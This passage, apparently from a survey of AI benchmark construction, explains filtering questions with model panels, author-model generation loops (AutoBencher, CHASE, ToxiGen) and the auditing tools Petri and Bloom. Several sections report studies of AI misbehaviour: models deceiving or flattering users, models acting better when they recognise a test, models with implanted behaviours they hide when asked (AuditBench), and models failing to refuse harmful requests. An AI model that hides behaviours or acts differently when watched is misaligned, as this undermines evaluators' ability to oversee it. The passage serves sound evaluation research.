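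GPT-4o scored 38.2%, well above zero, because the team kept any question with at least one wrong answer out of four. The team also tested Anthropic's Claude models to see whether the questions were hard only for OpenAI's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 28.9%, so they concluded that the questions were probably hard for leading models in general. But Claude declined to answer 35% of the questions, while GPT-4o declined only 1%. On the questions each model attempted, Claude was right 44.5% of the time and GPT-4o 38.0%. The check rules out a dataset that is hard for GPT-4o and easy for all other models, but GPT-4o could still be at a smaller disadvantage.

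BrowseComp applies a stricter check to questions that require searching the web. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are hard to find and easy to verify. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the question writers confirmed that ChatGPT failed each question both with and without browsing. They also tried an early version of Deep Research, an OpenAI system that searches the web at length and writes up what it finds. Since two of these systems could search, a question that one good search could answer would probably be rejected.

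### BIG-Bench Extra Hard and ZeroBench

A builder can also make a whole type of question harder instead of discarding individual questions. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) starts from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 reasoning tasks on which the best models scored above 90%, and replaces each task with a harder one that tests a similar skill. One new task, for example, is to sort words by an alphabet with two letters swapped.

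The team used two Google models as references, Gemini 1.5 Flash and an experimental "thinking" version of Gemini that reasons at length before answering. They tested both on each draft of a task, and made the task harder or replaced it until both scored below 70%. They chose these models partly for their speed, because they had to test every new draft.

To make a task harder, Kazemi and colleagues sometimes had to look at how a model solved it. In one task, the solver works out whether an expression such as "(not True) or False" is true. They first made the expressions much longer, but one reference model still did well because it turned each expression into a line of Python code. They then replaced some of the terms with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which code alone can't evaluate. They point out that if that model hadn't used code, they might have stopped at the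 longer expressions, and the task would have been too easy for models that did use code.

The tasks were hard for other models too. OpenAI's o3-mini exceeded 70% on only five of the 23 tasks according to the study's results table (four according to its text), and DeepSeek R1 did so on three. The team calculated overall scores as a harmonic mean, an average that falls sharply if a model does badly on even a few tasks. The thinking Gemini, one of the two reference models, scored 20.2%, compared with 44.8% for o3-mini and 6.8% for DeepSeek R1. Kazemi and colleagues warn that a fair comparison between reference models and others may not be possible.

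This method judges a task by its average score instead of discarding items one by one, so a question with a wrong answer key had no better chance of staying in than a sound one. However, it works best for tasks whose rules a builder can easily change, and a builder can't make a question about a fact of medieval law harder by adding steps.

ZeroBench, a set of 100 visual puzzles from 2025, is at the other extreme. Its builders wanted puzzles that no model of the day could solve, and every model they tested scored zero. That leaves the most room for progress, but the benchmark couldn't rank those models when it came out. The builders also included easier sub-questions, on which the models' scores differed.

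### What a builder has to choose

The table compares the filters described so far with three more recent ones.

| Benchmark | Filter models | What stays in |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, filtered part | GPT-3, sampled several times | Questions it doesn't consistently get right |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Six models for text, four for images | Questions that all models fail (one may be right on multiple choice) |
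| SimpleQA | Four answers from OpenAI models | Questions with at least one wrong answer |
| BrowseComp | ChatGPT with and without browsing, early Deep Research | Questions that all of them fail |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | Two Gemini models | Tasks on which both score below 70% |
| FACTS Parametric | Five models with public weights | Questions that all five fail |
| ARCH-B | Four models from different companies | Questions that at most two get right |
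| APEX-Accounting | Three models from different companies | The groups of tasks with the lowest average scores |

Adding models to a panel can make a benchmark harder or easier, depending on how many of them must fail an item for it to be kept. Suppose each model independently fails an item with the same probability f. The chance that all n models fail is then fⁿ, and the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. The table below shows how likely an item is to be kept by a panel of four under different rules.

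| Chance that a model fails the item | One model, must fail | Four models, all must fail | Four models, at least two must fail | Four models, at least one must fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.01% | 5% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 69% | 94% |
| 90% | 90% | 66% | 99.6% | 99.99% |

If a question is kept only when every model fails it, each added model removes more questions, and almost no easy ones remain. Adding a model has the opposite effect when one failure is enough, because the new model may fail easy questions that the others answer correctly. This is why adding GPT-3.5 made SimpleQA easier. If every model had been required to fail, the three GPT-4 versions would still have excluded most of the easy questions. Real models tend to fail the same questions, so the two rules differ less in practice than in the table.

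*ARCH-B* (2026) generated 2,200 questions automatically and tested them on Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pixtral Large and GPT-4.1. All four models failed 147 questions, exactly one model was right on 256, and two were right on 610. Keeping only the questions that all four failed would have left 7% of the pool. Allowing one right answer would have kept 18%, and the rule *ARCH-B* used, at most two right answers, kept 46%. A stricter rule therefore needs a much larger pool to fill a benchmark of the same size. That is easy when a program generates the questions and much harder when professors write them. *ARCH-B* also notes that the questions all four models failed might be ambiguous or invalid, so a strict rule leaves reviewers with a larger share of suspect questions.

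The same formulas apply to repeated attempts by one model. An item that a model solves half of the time has a 50% chance of surviving one attempt, but a 6% chance of surviving four if the model must fail them all. Requiring repeated failure removes most of the items that survive because the model failed by chance, which are also the ones that let a filter model score above zero on a retest. Four attempts cost four times as much as one. TruthfulQA used repeated attempts to keep more questions, since a single bad answer could keep a question in.

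Repeated attempts also let a builder estimate how often each model solves an item. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) compares rules based on these rates. One rule keeps an item if the panel's average success rate is within a set range, such as 5% to 95%. This removes items that all models always fail or all models always solve, since neither kind helps distinguish between the models.

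However, an average success rate can hide large differences between models. If eight of nine models always solve an item and the ninth never does, the average is 89% and the item stays. A rule that keeps an item only if at least one model's own success rate lies within the range would drop this item, because every model's rate is either 0% or 100%. Dropping it would be a mistake if the builder wants to tell the ninth model apart from the others.

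**Single items or groups.** *APEX-Accounting* (2026) filtered groups of related tasks, which it calls worlds. Leading models scored too high on its 599 candidate tasks to be told apart. It averaged the scores of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the 16 hardest tasks in each world and kept the ten worlds with the lowest averages. One unlucky attempt can decide whether a single item is kept, but it has much less effect on a 16-task average. The 16 tasks can still differ widely in difficulty, so some fairly easy ones may remain.

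The strongest models filter out the most questions, but benchmark builders usually want to test those models too, and a model is at a disadvantage on questions kept because it failed them. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tried to avoid this in FACTS Parametric, a set of 2,104 factual questions based on what people commonly look up. They filtered with five models whose weights are public and reported results for other models, which are available only through their developers' services.

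At release, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on the filtered benchmark, GPT-5 55.8% and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6%. That spread makes the benchmark useful for ranking models, but filtering with the leading models would probably have made it harder. Using different models for filtering and testing also doesn't make the two fully independent, because models from different companies share many of their errors.

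A filter model without web search will fail many questions that are easy to look up. Whether that matters depends on the skill the builder wants to test. FACTS Parametric tests what models remember, so its filter models had no search tools. For FACTS Search, a companion set of 1,884 questions about using the web, Cheng and colleagues removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. This made the remaining questions more likely to require a search, but it didn't make the searching difficult.

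To make the searching difficult as well, they filtered some of the questions with search on. They dropped any of the 268 questions combining facts from several Wikipedia articles that Gemini solved with standard search tools. The people who wrote another 328 questions had to confirm that Gemini 1.5 failed even with search. The largest group, 932 questions that require two linked facts, had no such filter, but Gemini models of the time still got only 38% of them right with search and 30% without. Running a model with search takes longer and costs more than having it answer from memory, so filtering without tools first and using search only on the remaining questions can save money.

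Human review takes less work after filtering than before, because reviewers read only the items the model failed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate items have wrong answer keys, and the filter model solves 90% of the sound items but never matches a wrong key. Then 95 sound items and all 50 faulty ones survive, so reviewers read 145 items instead of 1,000. If they catch four out of five faulty items and reject no sound ones, the final set has 10 faulty items among 105 in either order.

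Humanity's Last Exam, FACTS and ARCH-B put most of their human review after the filter. APEX-Accounting applied its filter to tasks that experts had already approved, so the experts did some of their work on tasks that the filter then removed. Filtering after review makes more sense when reviewers repair items instead of just rejecting them.

For FACTS Parametric, Gemini 2.5 Pro used search to produce provisional answer keys, and a filter model "failed" a question if its answer differed from the key. Three people later checked each surviving question and could correct its answer. If a provisional key was wrong, one of the filter models may have given the right answer. A question whose key was corrected therefore needs to go through the filter again to show that it is still hard.

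## Strong models as authors: writing questions that other models fail

Filtering needs many candidate questions. An author model can write them cheaply, and the benchmark's builder can steer it towards questions that other models get wrong.

The usual procedure is a loop. The author model proposes items, and one or more tested models answer them. A person, a program or a judge model then confirms which answers are real failures. The results go into the author model's next prompt, so the next items resemble the ones that caused failures or cover the topics with the lowest scores. After several rounds, the builder keeps the confirmed failures or generates a larger set of items on the hardest topics.

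### Early versions with GPT-3

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, split this work between GPT-3 and a person. Their tool, AdaTest, searches for a model's mistakes using tests that each pair an input with a rule about the output. For example, a sentiment classifier should not label "I am a racial minority" as negative.

The program puts about seven existing tests into GPT-3's prompt. It tends to put the ones that the tested model fails most clearly near the end, where they influence GPT-3's output most. GPT-3 writes 25 to 150 new tests, the tested model answers them, and the program ranks them by how badly the model failed. The person reads only the top few and keeps the valid ones, which can go into the next prompt.

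In one user's session, the classifier correctly gave "This is not good" no chance of being positive. The user steered the suggestions by repeatedly accepting ones in the same style, and the probability rose to 28% for a sentence about pizza, 60% for one about escargot, and 94% for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, an earlier tool for writing tests from templates. In a second study, 24 people without technical training looked for harmless political statements that a moderation model would classify as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with an improved copy of the Dynabench interface. The second comparison is less reliable because everyone used the Dynabench-style interface first and may have improved with practice.

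In AdaTest, a person decides whether each test is valid, so the method doesn't depend on GPT-3 getting the answers right, but it only works for questions the person can judge. In the second study, people wrote statements from their own political perspective and on behalf of the other side. Other raters approved their tests twice as often when they wrote from their own perspective.

In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to generate 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups for training and testing hate-speech classifiers. Half were meant to be hateful and half harmless. Each prompt contained example sentences of one kind, and GPT-3 continued in the same style. For most items, the label came from the kind of prompt rather than from a person.

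GPT-3 generated 14,174 of the statements while being steered by a classifier called HateBERT. At each word, the program scored possible continuations by combining GPT-3's probability for the word with HateBERT's probability for the wrong label. This pushed GPT-3 towards harmless text that HateBERT would label hateful, and hateful text that it would label harmless.

To test the steering, the team generated one statement with it and one without it for each of 125 prompts. HateBERT misclassified 26.4% of the steered statements and 16.8% of the others. However, steering a sentence towards what a classifier scores as harmless often changed its meaning and made it harmless. Human annotators agreed that the text from hateful prompts was toxic in 67.7% of cases without steering, but only 40.3% with it. Anyone who relied on the prompt's label would therefore count some correct classifications as failures.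 Hartvigsen and colleagues had people label a separate test set of 792 statements, but used the prompt labels for training.

### The answer-key problem

People can judge whether a sentence is positive or hateful without special knowledge. A reliable answer key is harder to get when the questions are difficult and the tested models are as capable as the model that wrote them. If the author model can solve its own problem, other models of similar ability probably can too, and if it can't, its answer key is probably wrong.

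Suppose an author model writes 1,000 problems with answer keys, and 900 of the keys are correct. A tested model is also right 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the author's. It fails 90 of the 900 problems with correct keys. On the 100 problems with wrong keys, it answers 90 correctly, but the benchmark marks those answers as failures. Half of these 180 apparent failures therefore come from wrong keys. Both models are wrong on the remaining ten problems, which add more failures from wrong keys whenever the two wrong answers differ. If the two models made exactly the same errors, every answer would match the key and the benchmark would contain no failures.

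The builder therefore needs a way to make an item easier to write than to answer. The author can have a source or tool that the tested models lack, or it can start from a known answer and build a difficult problem around it. A program can also compute or check the answer.

### Giving the author a source

In *AutoBencher*, Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024) gave their author model, GPT-4 Turbo, relevant Wikipedia articles. It wrote questions and took the answers from the articles, while the tested models had to answer from memory. For mathematics, it wrote Python code with each question, and the code's output became the answer key. The tested models couldn't run code. For questions in other languages, GPT-4 Turbo wrote them in English first, and a translation system translated them.

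The articles made the questions much harder. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote economics questions without them, both it and Claude 3 Opus answered nearly all the questions correctly, and the median model scored 95%. When it used the articles, the best model scored about 68%.

AutoBencher searches for topics that are difficult, instead of searching for individual questions. A factual topic must also be reasonably important, which Li and colleagues define as having a Wikipedia article with at least 500,000 views. They score each topic on three measures:

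difficulty = 1 − accuracy of the best model

separation = average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean

novelty = 1 − rank correlation between the actual accuracies and those predicted from existing benchmarks

If three models score 70%, 60% and 50%, the difficulty is 0.3 and the separation is about 0.07. The prediction comes from a linear regression on the models' results on older benchmarks. If the three models finish in the predicted order, the novelty is 0, and if they finish in the opposite order, it is 2. The overall score is

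score = novelty + difficulty + 10 × separation

Separation has a weight of 10 because its values are small.

The search for a factual dataset runs for eight rounds. In each round, GPT-4 Turbo proposes five topics after seeing the earlier topics and a weaker model's accuracy on each. For example, if the weaker model scored 90% on important events of the Second World War and 70% on the history of science, GPT-4 Turbo can next propose topics closer to the history of science. The program drops topics with too few page views, generates 50 questions on each remaining topic and tests the weaker model on them.

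This feedback covers only difficulty, because measuring novelty and separation requires testing all 17 models in the study. That testing happens at the end, when the program calculates the full score for every topic and generates 300 to 500 questions on the best one. A run costs about $15, and testing the 17 models adds about $45.

The table compares the results with MMLU subjects from the same fields. The last row gives the results for questions that crowdworkers wrote on the topics AutoBencher found.

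| | History: novelty | History: difficulty | Economics: novelty | Economics: difficulty | Science: novelty | Science: difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| AutoBencher without feedback between rounds | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| AutoBencher | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Crowdworkers, same topics | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

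On average across the three fields, AutoBencher raised novelty by 0.27 and difficulty by 0.23. Without feedback between rounds, the questions were easier in all three fields, and in science they were easier than MMLU.

The evidence that AutoBencher separates models better than MMLU is weaker than the evidence that its questions are harder and produce unexpected rankings. Li and colleagues report better separation, for example 0.026 in economics compared with 0.011 for MMLU, but the accuracies they list for individual models imply the opposite. The 17 models range from 27% to 88% on the MMLU economics subjects, with a separation of 0.15 under the study's own definition, and from 26% to 67% on AutoBencher's economics questions, with a separation of 0.07. MMLU also separates the models more in history and science.

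The unexpected rankings may come from the topics or from the way GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions. Google's Gemini Pro, for example, ranked sixth on the MMLU economics subjects but 15th on Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. It also ranked 14th on the Permian extinction and 16th on secret societies. When crowdworkers wrote about 50 questions on each topic, Gemini Pro rose to fifth on the extinction and eighth on secret societies. It again ranked 15th on Fordism, the only one of the three weaknesses that clearly remained.

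Li and colleagues interpret the crowdworker results more favourably, because novelty was still higher than on MMLU in every field. The topics seem to explain part of the effect. However, the crowdworkers' questions were easier than GPT-4 Turbo's in all three fields, so some of the difficulty of GPT-4 Turbo's questions came from how it wrote them.

Human reviewers found errors in about 5% of AutoBencher's answers, from 3% in mathematics and economics to 7% in history and science. For the factual questions, they checked whether the article supported the answer, which doesn't rule out other good answers. For example, the listed answer to a question about a "byproduct" of Ford's large wage increase is that it gave workers the means to become customers, but lower staff turnover would also be reasonable.

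The team also used AutoBencher to find categories of harmful requests that models fail to refuse. The model writing the requests needed no source for the answers, because the correct response was always a refusal. Models failed to refuse 38% of these requests, compared with 28% on HarmBench, an existing safety benchmark.

### Building a problem backwards from its answer

A source helps the author write questions about facts, but writing reasoning problems requires a different advantage. *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, the 2025 study with the decoy-question prompt, introduced CHASE, a method that starts from a simple problem with a known answer and makes the problem harder while keeping track of the answer.

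In the study's example, the answer to a simple problem is that Jack has 4 pens. Suppose the text says that he had 6 and gave 2 away. CHASE then extends the problem as follows.

1. The author model removes the question about Jack but keeps the information needed to answer it. The number 4 doesn't appear in the text.
2. It adds a sentence that depends on the missing number: "Jill has thrice as many pens as Jack has now." The new question asks how many pens Jill has. The author knows that Jack has 4, so it only has to multiply 4 by 3 to get 12.
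3. Other models check this step. If any of them gets a different answer, the program throws the new sentence away and tries again from the previous version.
4. The author repeats the process. It might add that Jill divides her pens equally between two boxes and ask how many are in each. The answer is 6, and the text no longer asks about the 12.

The author and the checkers handle one easy step at a time, but a tested model has to find and solve all the steps in order. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it solves 86% of three-step problems and 66% of eight-step ones. Errors in the answer key can accumulate in the same way, so the checks at each step matter.

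The CHASE team started with 2,300 school-level problems from existing datasets and extended them to between two and eight steps. GPT-4o-mini wrote the extended problems, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B checked them.

For questions about documents, the team hid the answer among irrelevant text. GPT-4o invented a person looking for information, such as a graduate student in New York who wants to refuse a rent increase. It wrote the question and an answer with several points, then assigned the points to different documents. Decoy questions, such as how to raise the rent when subletting, had their own documents. A second model checked that the documents contained every point of the correct answer and that the decoys didn't accidentally add another one. On average, each item has about three relevant documents and eight irrelevant ones.

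Code allows a stricter check because it can be run. GPT-4o-mini wrote many small Python functions, then combined at least four of them into a larger function and described the result in words. The description became the question, and the larger function became the answer key. GPT-4o-mini also wrote a test that implemented the same logic separately, and the team dropped any item for which the test and the function gave different results.

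Gemini 1.5 Flash then had to write a working solution from the description and the relevant small functions, to check that the description contained enough information. The tested models had a harder task because the team also gave them 100 irrelevant functions spread over ten files. Of 2,000 attempted items, 590 passed all the checks.

Running the code shows that the answer key and the test agree on some sample inputs, but not that the description matches what the code does. One model wrote all three, so a misunderstanding could affect all of them. The team reviewed 100 items by hand and found three such errors, fewer than in the other two datasets.

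| | Documents | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
| Items | 671 | 500 | 500 |
| Best score (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 63.2% | 38.2% | 65.4% |
| Author model's own score | 55.3% | 18.8% | 48.4% |
| Errors in 100 reviewed items | 6 | 3 | 7 |

The author models did badly on their own items, partly because of filtering. In all three datasets, the team randomly removed some of the items that GPT-4o-mini could solve, including about 75% of such items in mathematics. If GPT-4o-mini always gave the same answer to the same problem, its score of 48% on the remaining mathematics items would correspond to about 79% before filtering. GPT-4o-mini scores 94% on GSM8K, one of the two sources of the original problems, so the extra steps probably made the problems harder even without the filter.

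A comparison with simpler prompting gives better evidence for the method, because the simpler prompting produced problems that were easier and less reliable. The team asked a model directly for harder versions of GSM8K problems and filtered them in the same proportion. Of 100 problems, 34 had errors, such as an ambiguous text or a wrong answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 82% and 89%, compared with 60% to 65% on the CHASE problems.

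CHASE is limited in the kind of difficulty it can create. Its mathematics problems are hard because they combine many easy steps, and its other items are hard because the useful information is scattered through a long text. A model might handle both and still fail a problem that needs one original idea, and CHASE has no obvious way to produce such problems. Setting it up for each new task also takes a lot of trial and error. Each of the three datasets cost $40 to $150 to generate, but the team estimates that their other experiments, including those used to design the method, cost over $1,000.

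### Rewriting prompts with a fixed standard

An author model can also change the prompt while the description of a correct answer stays the same, as Khandelwal did with the 45 prompts in AdversaBench. The author model could restate a prompt, change its framing, or add a misleading or conflicting requirement. The program picked the kind of change at random one time in five, and otherwise used whichever kind had worked best so far for that type of task.

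The author doesn't have to solve anything if the standard is fixed in advance, but the standard must still fit the rewritten prompt. One original prompt requires both a summary in exactly three sentences and a detailed explanation. The fixed standard requires three sentences. The tested model wrote several paragraphs, which two judges marked as a failure and one accepted. The tie-breaking model also marked the answer as a failure, although a reader might reasonably say that the prompt's two requirements were incompatible. Adding another conflicting requirement can make this worse, because an answer that meets the new requirement may fail the old standard. No independent person checked the standards.

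Since every prompt eventually caused a failure, the number of attempts is more informative than the failure rate. Reasoning and tool-use prompts took 1.1 attempts on average, while instruction-following prompts took 2.4. These averages appear to cover only the 30 prompts of a pilot study, ten of each type.

The judges' agreement is also less reassuring than it looks. Pairs of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of the answers, but each judge voted "failure" at least 90% of the time. Two judges who voted that way at random would agree about as often. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement, is therefore close to zero:

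kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For one pair, this is (0.867 − 0.873) ÷ (1 − 0.873), or about −0.05. There are too few "pass" votes to tell from this figure whether the judges would agree on difficult cases.

The only evidence that the prompts are hard for a stronger model is a test of 15 prompts on Llama 3.3 70B, and Khandelwal gives no success rate for it. The prompts that transferred best to the stronger model had ambiguous or conflicting requirements, which also makes them the most likely to be unfair. AdversaBench is useful as a small, complete example of the loop, but it doesn't show that the loop produces good questions for leading models.

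### Writing scenarios instead of questions

In tests of behaviour, such as whether a model flatters or deceives users, the author model writes a situation in which the behaviour might occur, and a judge model decides whether it did. These tests don't need questions that other models answer incorrectly. The hard part is writing a realistic situation that gives the tested model a real opportunity to behave badly.

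Anthropic released Petri, a tool for this, in October 2025. People write short "seed instructions" that describe a situation, and an author model, which Anthropic calls the auditor, turns each one into a conversation. The auditor plays the user and invents the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. A judge model then scores the transcript for traits such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests.

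The first version had 111 seed instructions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) increased the number to 181 and used two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which produced 362 conversations for each tested model. Three judge models from different companies scored each conversation, so no result depended on a single auditor or judge. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many instructions give a model a chance to show the trait being measured, and that number is largely arbitrary.

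Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. To make the conversations more realistic, Anthropic rewrote the seed instructions and added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions. If an action looks implausible, the auditor has to rewrite it before the tested model sees it. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models said they were being tested.

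The changes also made the opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious, and some models missed them. A lower score could therefore mean either that a model behaved well or that it never noticed the opportunity.

A later version of Petri can test a model with its real system prompt and the software that surrounds it in use. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to make it independent of any AI company.

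Petri explores many kinds of behaviour, whereas *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a second Anthropic tool, measures how often one behaviour occurs. It works in four stages. A model first reads a researcher's description of the behaviour and any example conversations, and writes a more detailed explanation. It then invents scenarios, each with a situation, a user and a system prompt. Next, it acts out the scenarios with the tested model, again playing the user and the tools. Finally, a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and another model summarises the whole set.

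Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models on four behaviours, with three sets of 100 conversations for each combination of model and behaviour. One behaviour was encouraging delusions, for example by agreeing with a user who claims to communicate telepathically with a pet. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. Claude Opus 4.1 was both author and judge, so self-bias may be a concern, especially where Claude models were among those tested.

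To check the judge, the team scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. The team had refined the judge's instructions by looking at these two models' mistakes, so other models might do better with instructions designed for them. Forty conversations covering 12 behaviours are also too few to check the judge on each behaviour separately.

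The second check used ten models with system prompts that gave each an unusual habit, such as excessive flattery. Bloom measured clearly more of the habit in nine of them than in the same models without the prompt. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model already showed about as often.

This was a fairly easy test, because Bloom looked for the habit using the same description that had produced it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides harder cases: 56 models with implanted behaviours that they don't disclose when asked.

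The choice of author model can also change Bloom's results considerably. Gupta and colleagues had four author models act out the same scenarios with a model whose system prompt made it increasingly cheerful during a conversation. On the ten-point scale, this model scored only about one point higher than the ordinary model when GPT-5 was the author, but about six points higher with the other authors. A low score can therefore mean that the author model was bad at bringing out the behaviour, even if the tested model shows it often.

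## What deliberately hard questions reveal that ordinary benchmarks miss

The argument for deliberately searching for questions that a model fails has three premises: some failures are so rare in ordinary use that a test of normal size will probably miss them, some of these rare failures matter, and a directed search can find them with far fewer questions than random sampling. If these are true, a set of questions found by searching will reveal weaknesses that a random sample of the same size would miss. A random sample of ordinary questions is still simpler to collect, and its score is easier to interpret.

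### Why rare failures need a search

Take a model that fails one ordinary request in 1,000. The chance that a test of n random items includes at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

A model that fails one request in 1,000 has about a 39% chance of failing at least one item on a benchmark of 500 ordinary requests, so it will get a perfect score more often than not. A perfect score is fairly weak evidence of reliability, since a model that fails one request in 170 still has a 5% chance of getting a perfect score.

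A model can also fail the same request on some attempts and not on others. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. It first took one answer per request, with the model always choosing the most likely next word, and then sampled 10,000 answers per request. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests in the first test, and to 74.0% of them at least once in the second. The share rose from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo 3 7B.

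A judge model decided which answers were harmful, and with so many samples, even a very accurate judge could distort the results. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests. But it would then have done so for about the same share of requests to Olmo. Unless the judge was much less accurate on some models than on others, its mistakes can't explain most of the increase for Llama and Qwen.

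How much a rare failure matters depends on how many people use the model and what the failure does. If one request in a million fails, a model that gets a million requests a day will fail about once a day, and one that gets a billion will fail about a thousand times. That is tolerable if the failure is a wrong film title. But Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a single failure could be catastrophic if the model gives, for example, instructions for making a poisonous gas. Small error rates also add up when a model works through a long task by itself. If it gets each step right 97% of the time and one error ruins the result, it will fail more than half of 23-step tasks.

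The third premise, that a model's failures cluster in certain kinds of request, is less obvious. Search wouldn't help if failures were spread evenly over everything people ask. In the example, the overall failure rate of one in 1,000 could come entirely from one kind of request that makes up 0.5% of ordinary use and that the model fails one time in five. Ten items of that kind have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of showing at least one failure. A random test would need about 2,230 items for the same chance.

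This comparison leaves out the work of finding the right kind of request. A builder with no idea where to look could divide ordinary use into 200 equally common kinds and test ten items of each, but that takes 2,000 items, which is hardly better than random sampling. Targeting therefore saves items when the builder has evidence of where to look, such as the weaker model's scores that guided AutoBencher from one topic to the next. It also saves items when testing later models, because checking each one for a known weakness takes only ten.

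Without a clue to where a model fails, researchers need a very large random sample of questions, and people have to check the answer key. Bowman and Dahl estimate that having ten people label each of 500,000 items would cost over $1 million, even for a fairly simple task like natural language inference.

There is some direct evidence that failures cluster. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues found that a few requests often account for much of the risk.

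### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that applies this kind of search to easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026) started with widely shared social-media posts of new models making elementary mistakes. They added public lists of failures and elementary-level reasoning exams to get a pilot set of 500 prompts, which they sorted into 23 narrow abilities, such as counting objects or identifying colours. Then they wrote new "seed" prompts for each ability.

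The team kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four rollouts. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's own Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The team also applied three "virality criteria": the task had to be easy to explain, people had to be able to solve it without expertise, and a leading model's failure had to look absurd.

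The filter is loose because each seed question had 20 chances to cause an error. If every model independently fails a question 5% of the time, the question has a 64% chance of passing the filter. At a 1% failure rate, the chance is still 18%. By contrast, Humanity's Last Exam, whose name the new benchmark plays on, generally required every filter model to fail.

321 seeds met the requirements. The final set has 544 prompts in 136 families and covers 20 of the 23 abilities. Each family has a seed and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). In one prompt, the model must look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Google published 112 of the prompts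 and keeps the other 432 private so that developers can't train on them.

The team tested 18 models without web search or code, taking six answers to each prompt. The main score counts a family as solved only if the model answers all four prompts correctly in four attempts each, for a total of 16 correct answers. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but solved only 85.8% of the families on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% of single attempts and 92.4% of the families. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 73.7% of the families, and the weakest model solved 18.6%.

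The top five models all reached 100% on a lenient version of the family score, which credits a model for succeeding at least once in repeated attempts. Their failures therefore come mostly from inconsistency rather than an inability to do the tasks.

Some of the drop from 97.8% to 92.4% comes from the scoring rule, since any model that makes errors is less likely to get 16 answers in a row right than one. If Astra's errors had been independent and spread evenly over the prompts, it would have solved only 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, of the families. It solved many more because its errors were concentrated in a few families. If all the errors fell in the 7.6% of families it didn't solve, it got about 29% of the prompts in those families wrong (2.2 ÷ 7.6). This resembles the earlier example, where a model with a very low overall failure rate failed one kind of request one time in five.

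Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, attributes 31% of them to misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% to miscounting objects. Prompts with images make up 58% of the set, so they would be expected to cause more than half of the errors anyway, but the figures imply roughly twice as many errors per prompt with images as without.

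Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. This is probably because a model that misreads a picture will reason from the wrong facts, however long it thinks. A text-only exam of expert knowledge can't reveal this weakness.

It is less clear how the models compare with people. Human raters averaged 90.8% on the seeds, Faisal reports, even though the team kept only seeds that at least three of four raters had answered correctly. The best models therefore made fewer errors per answer than the raters. But the raters made only one attempt, so there is no human score for 16 correct answers in a row. Leading models are inconsistent on easy questions, but people may well be too.

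### How often a searched failure happens in ordinary use

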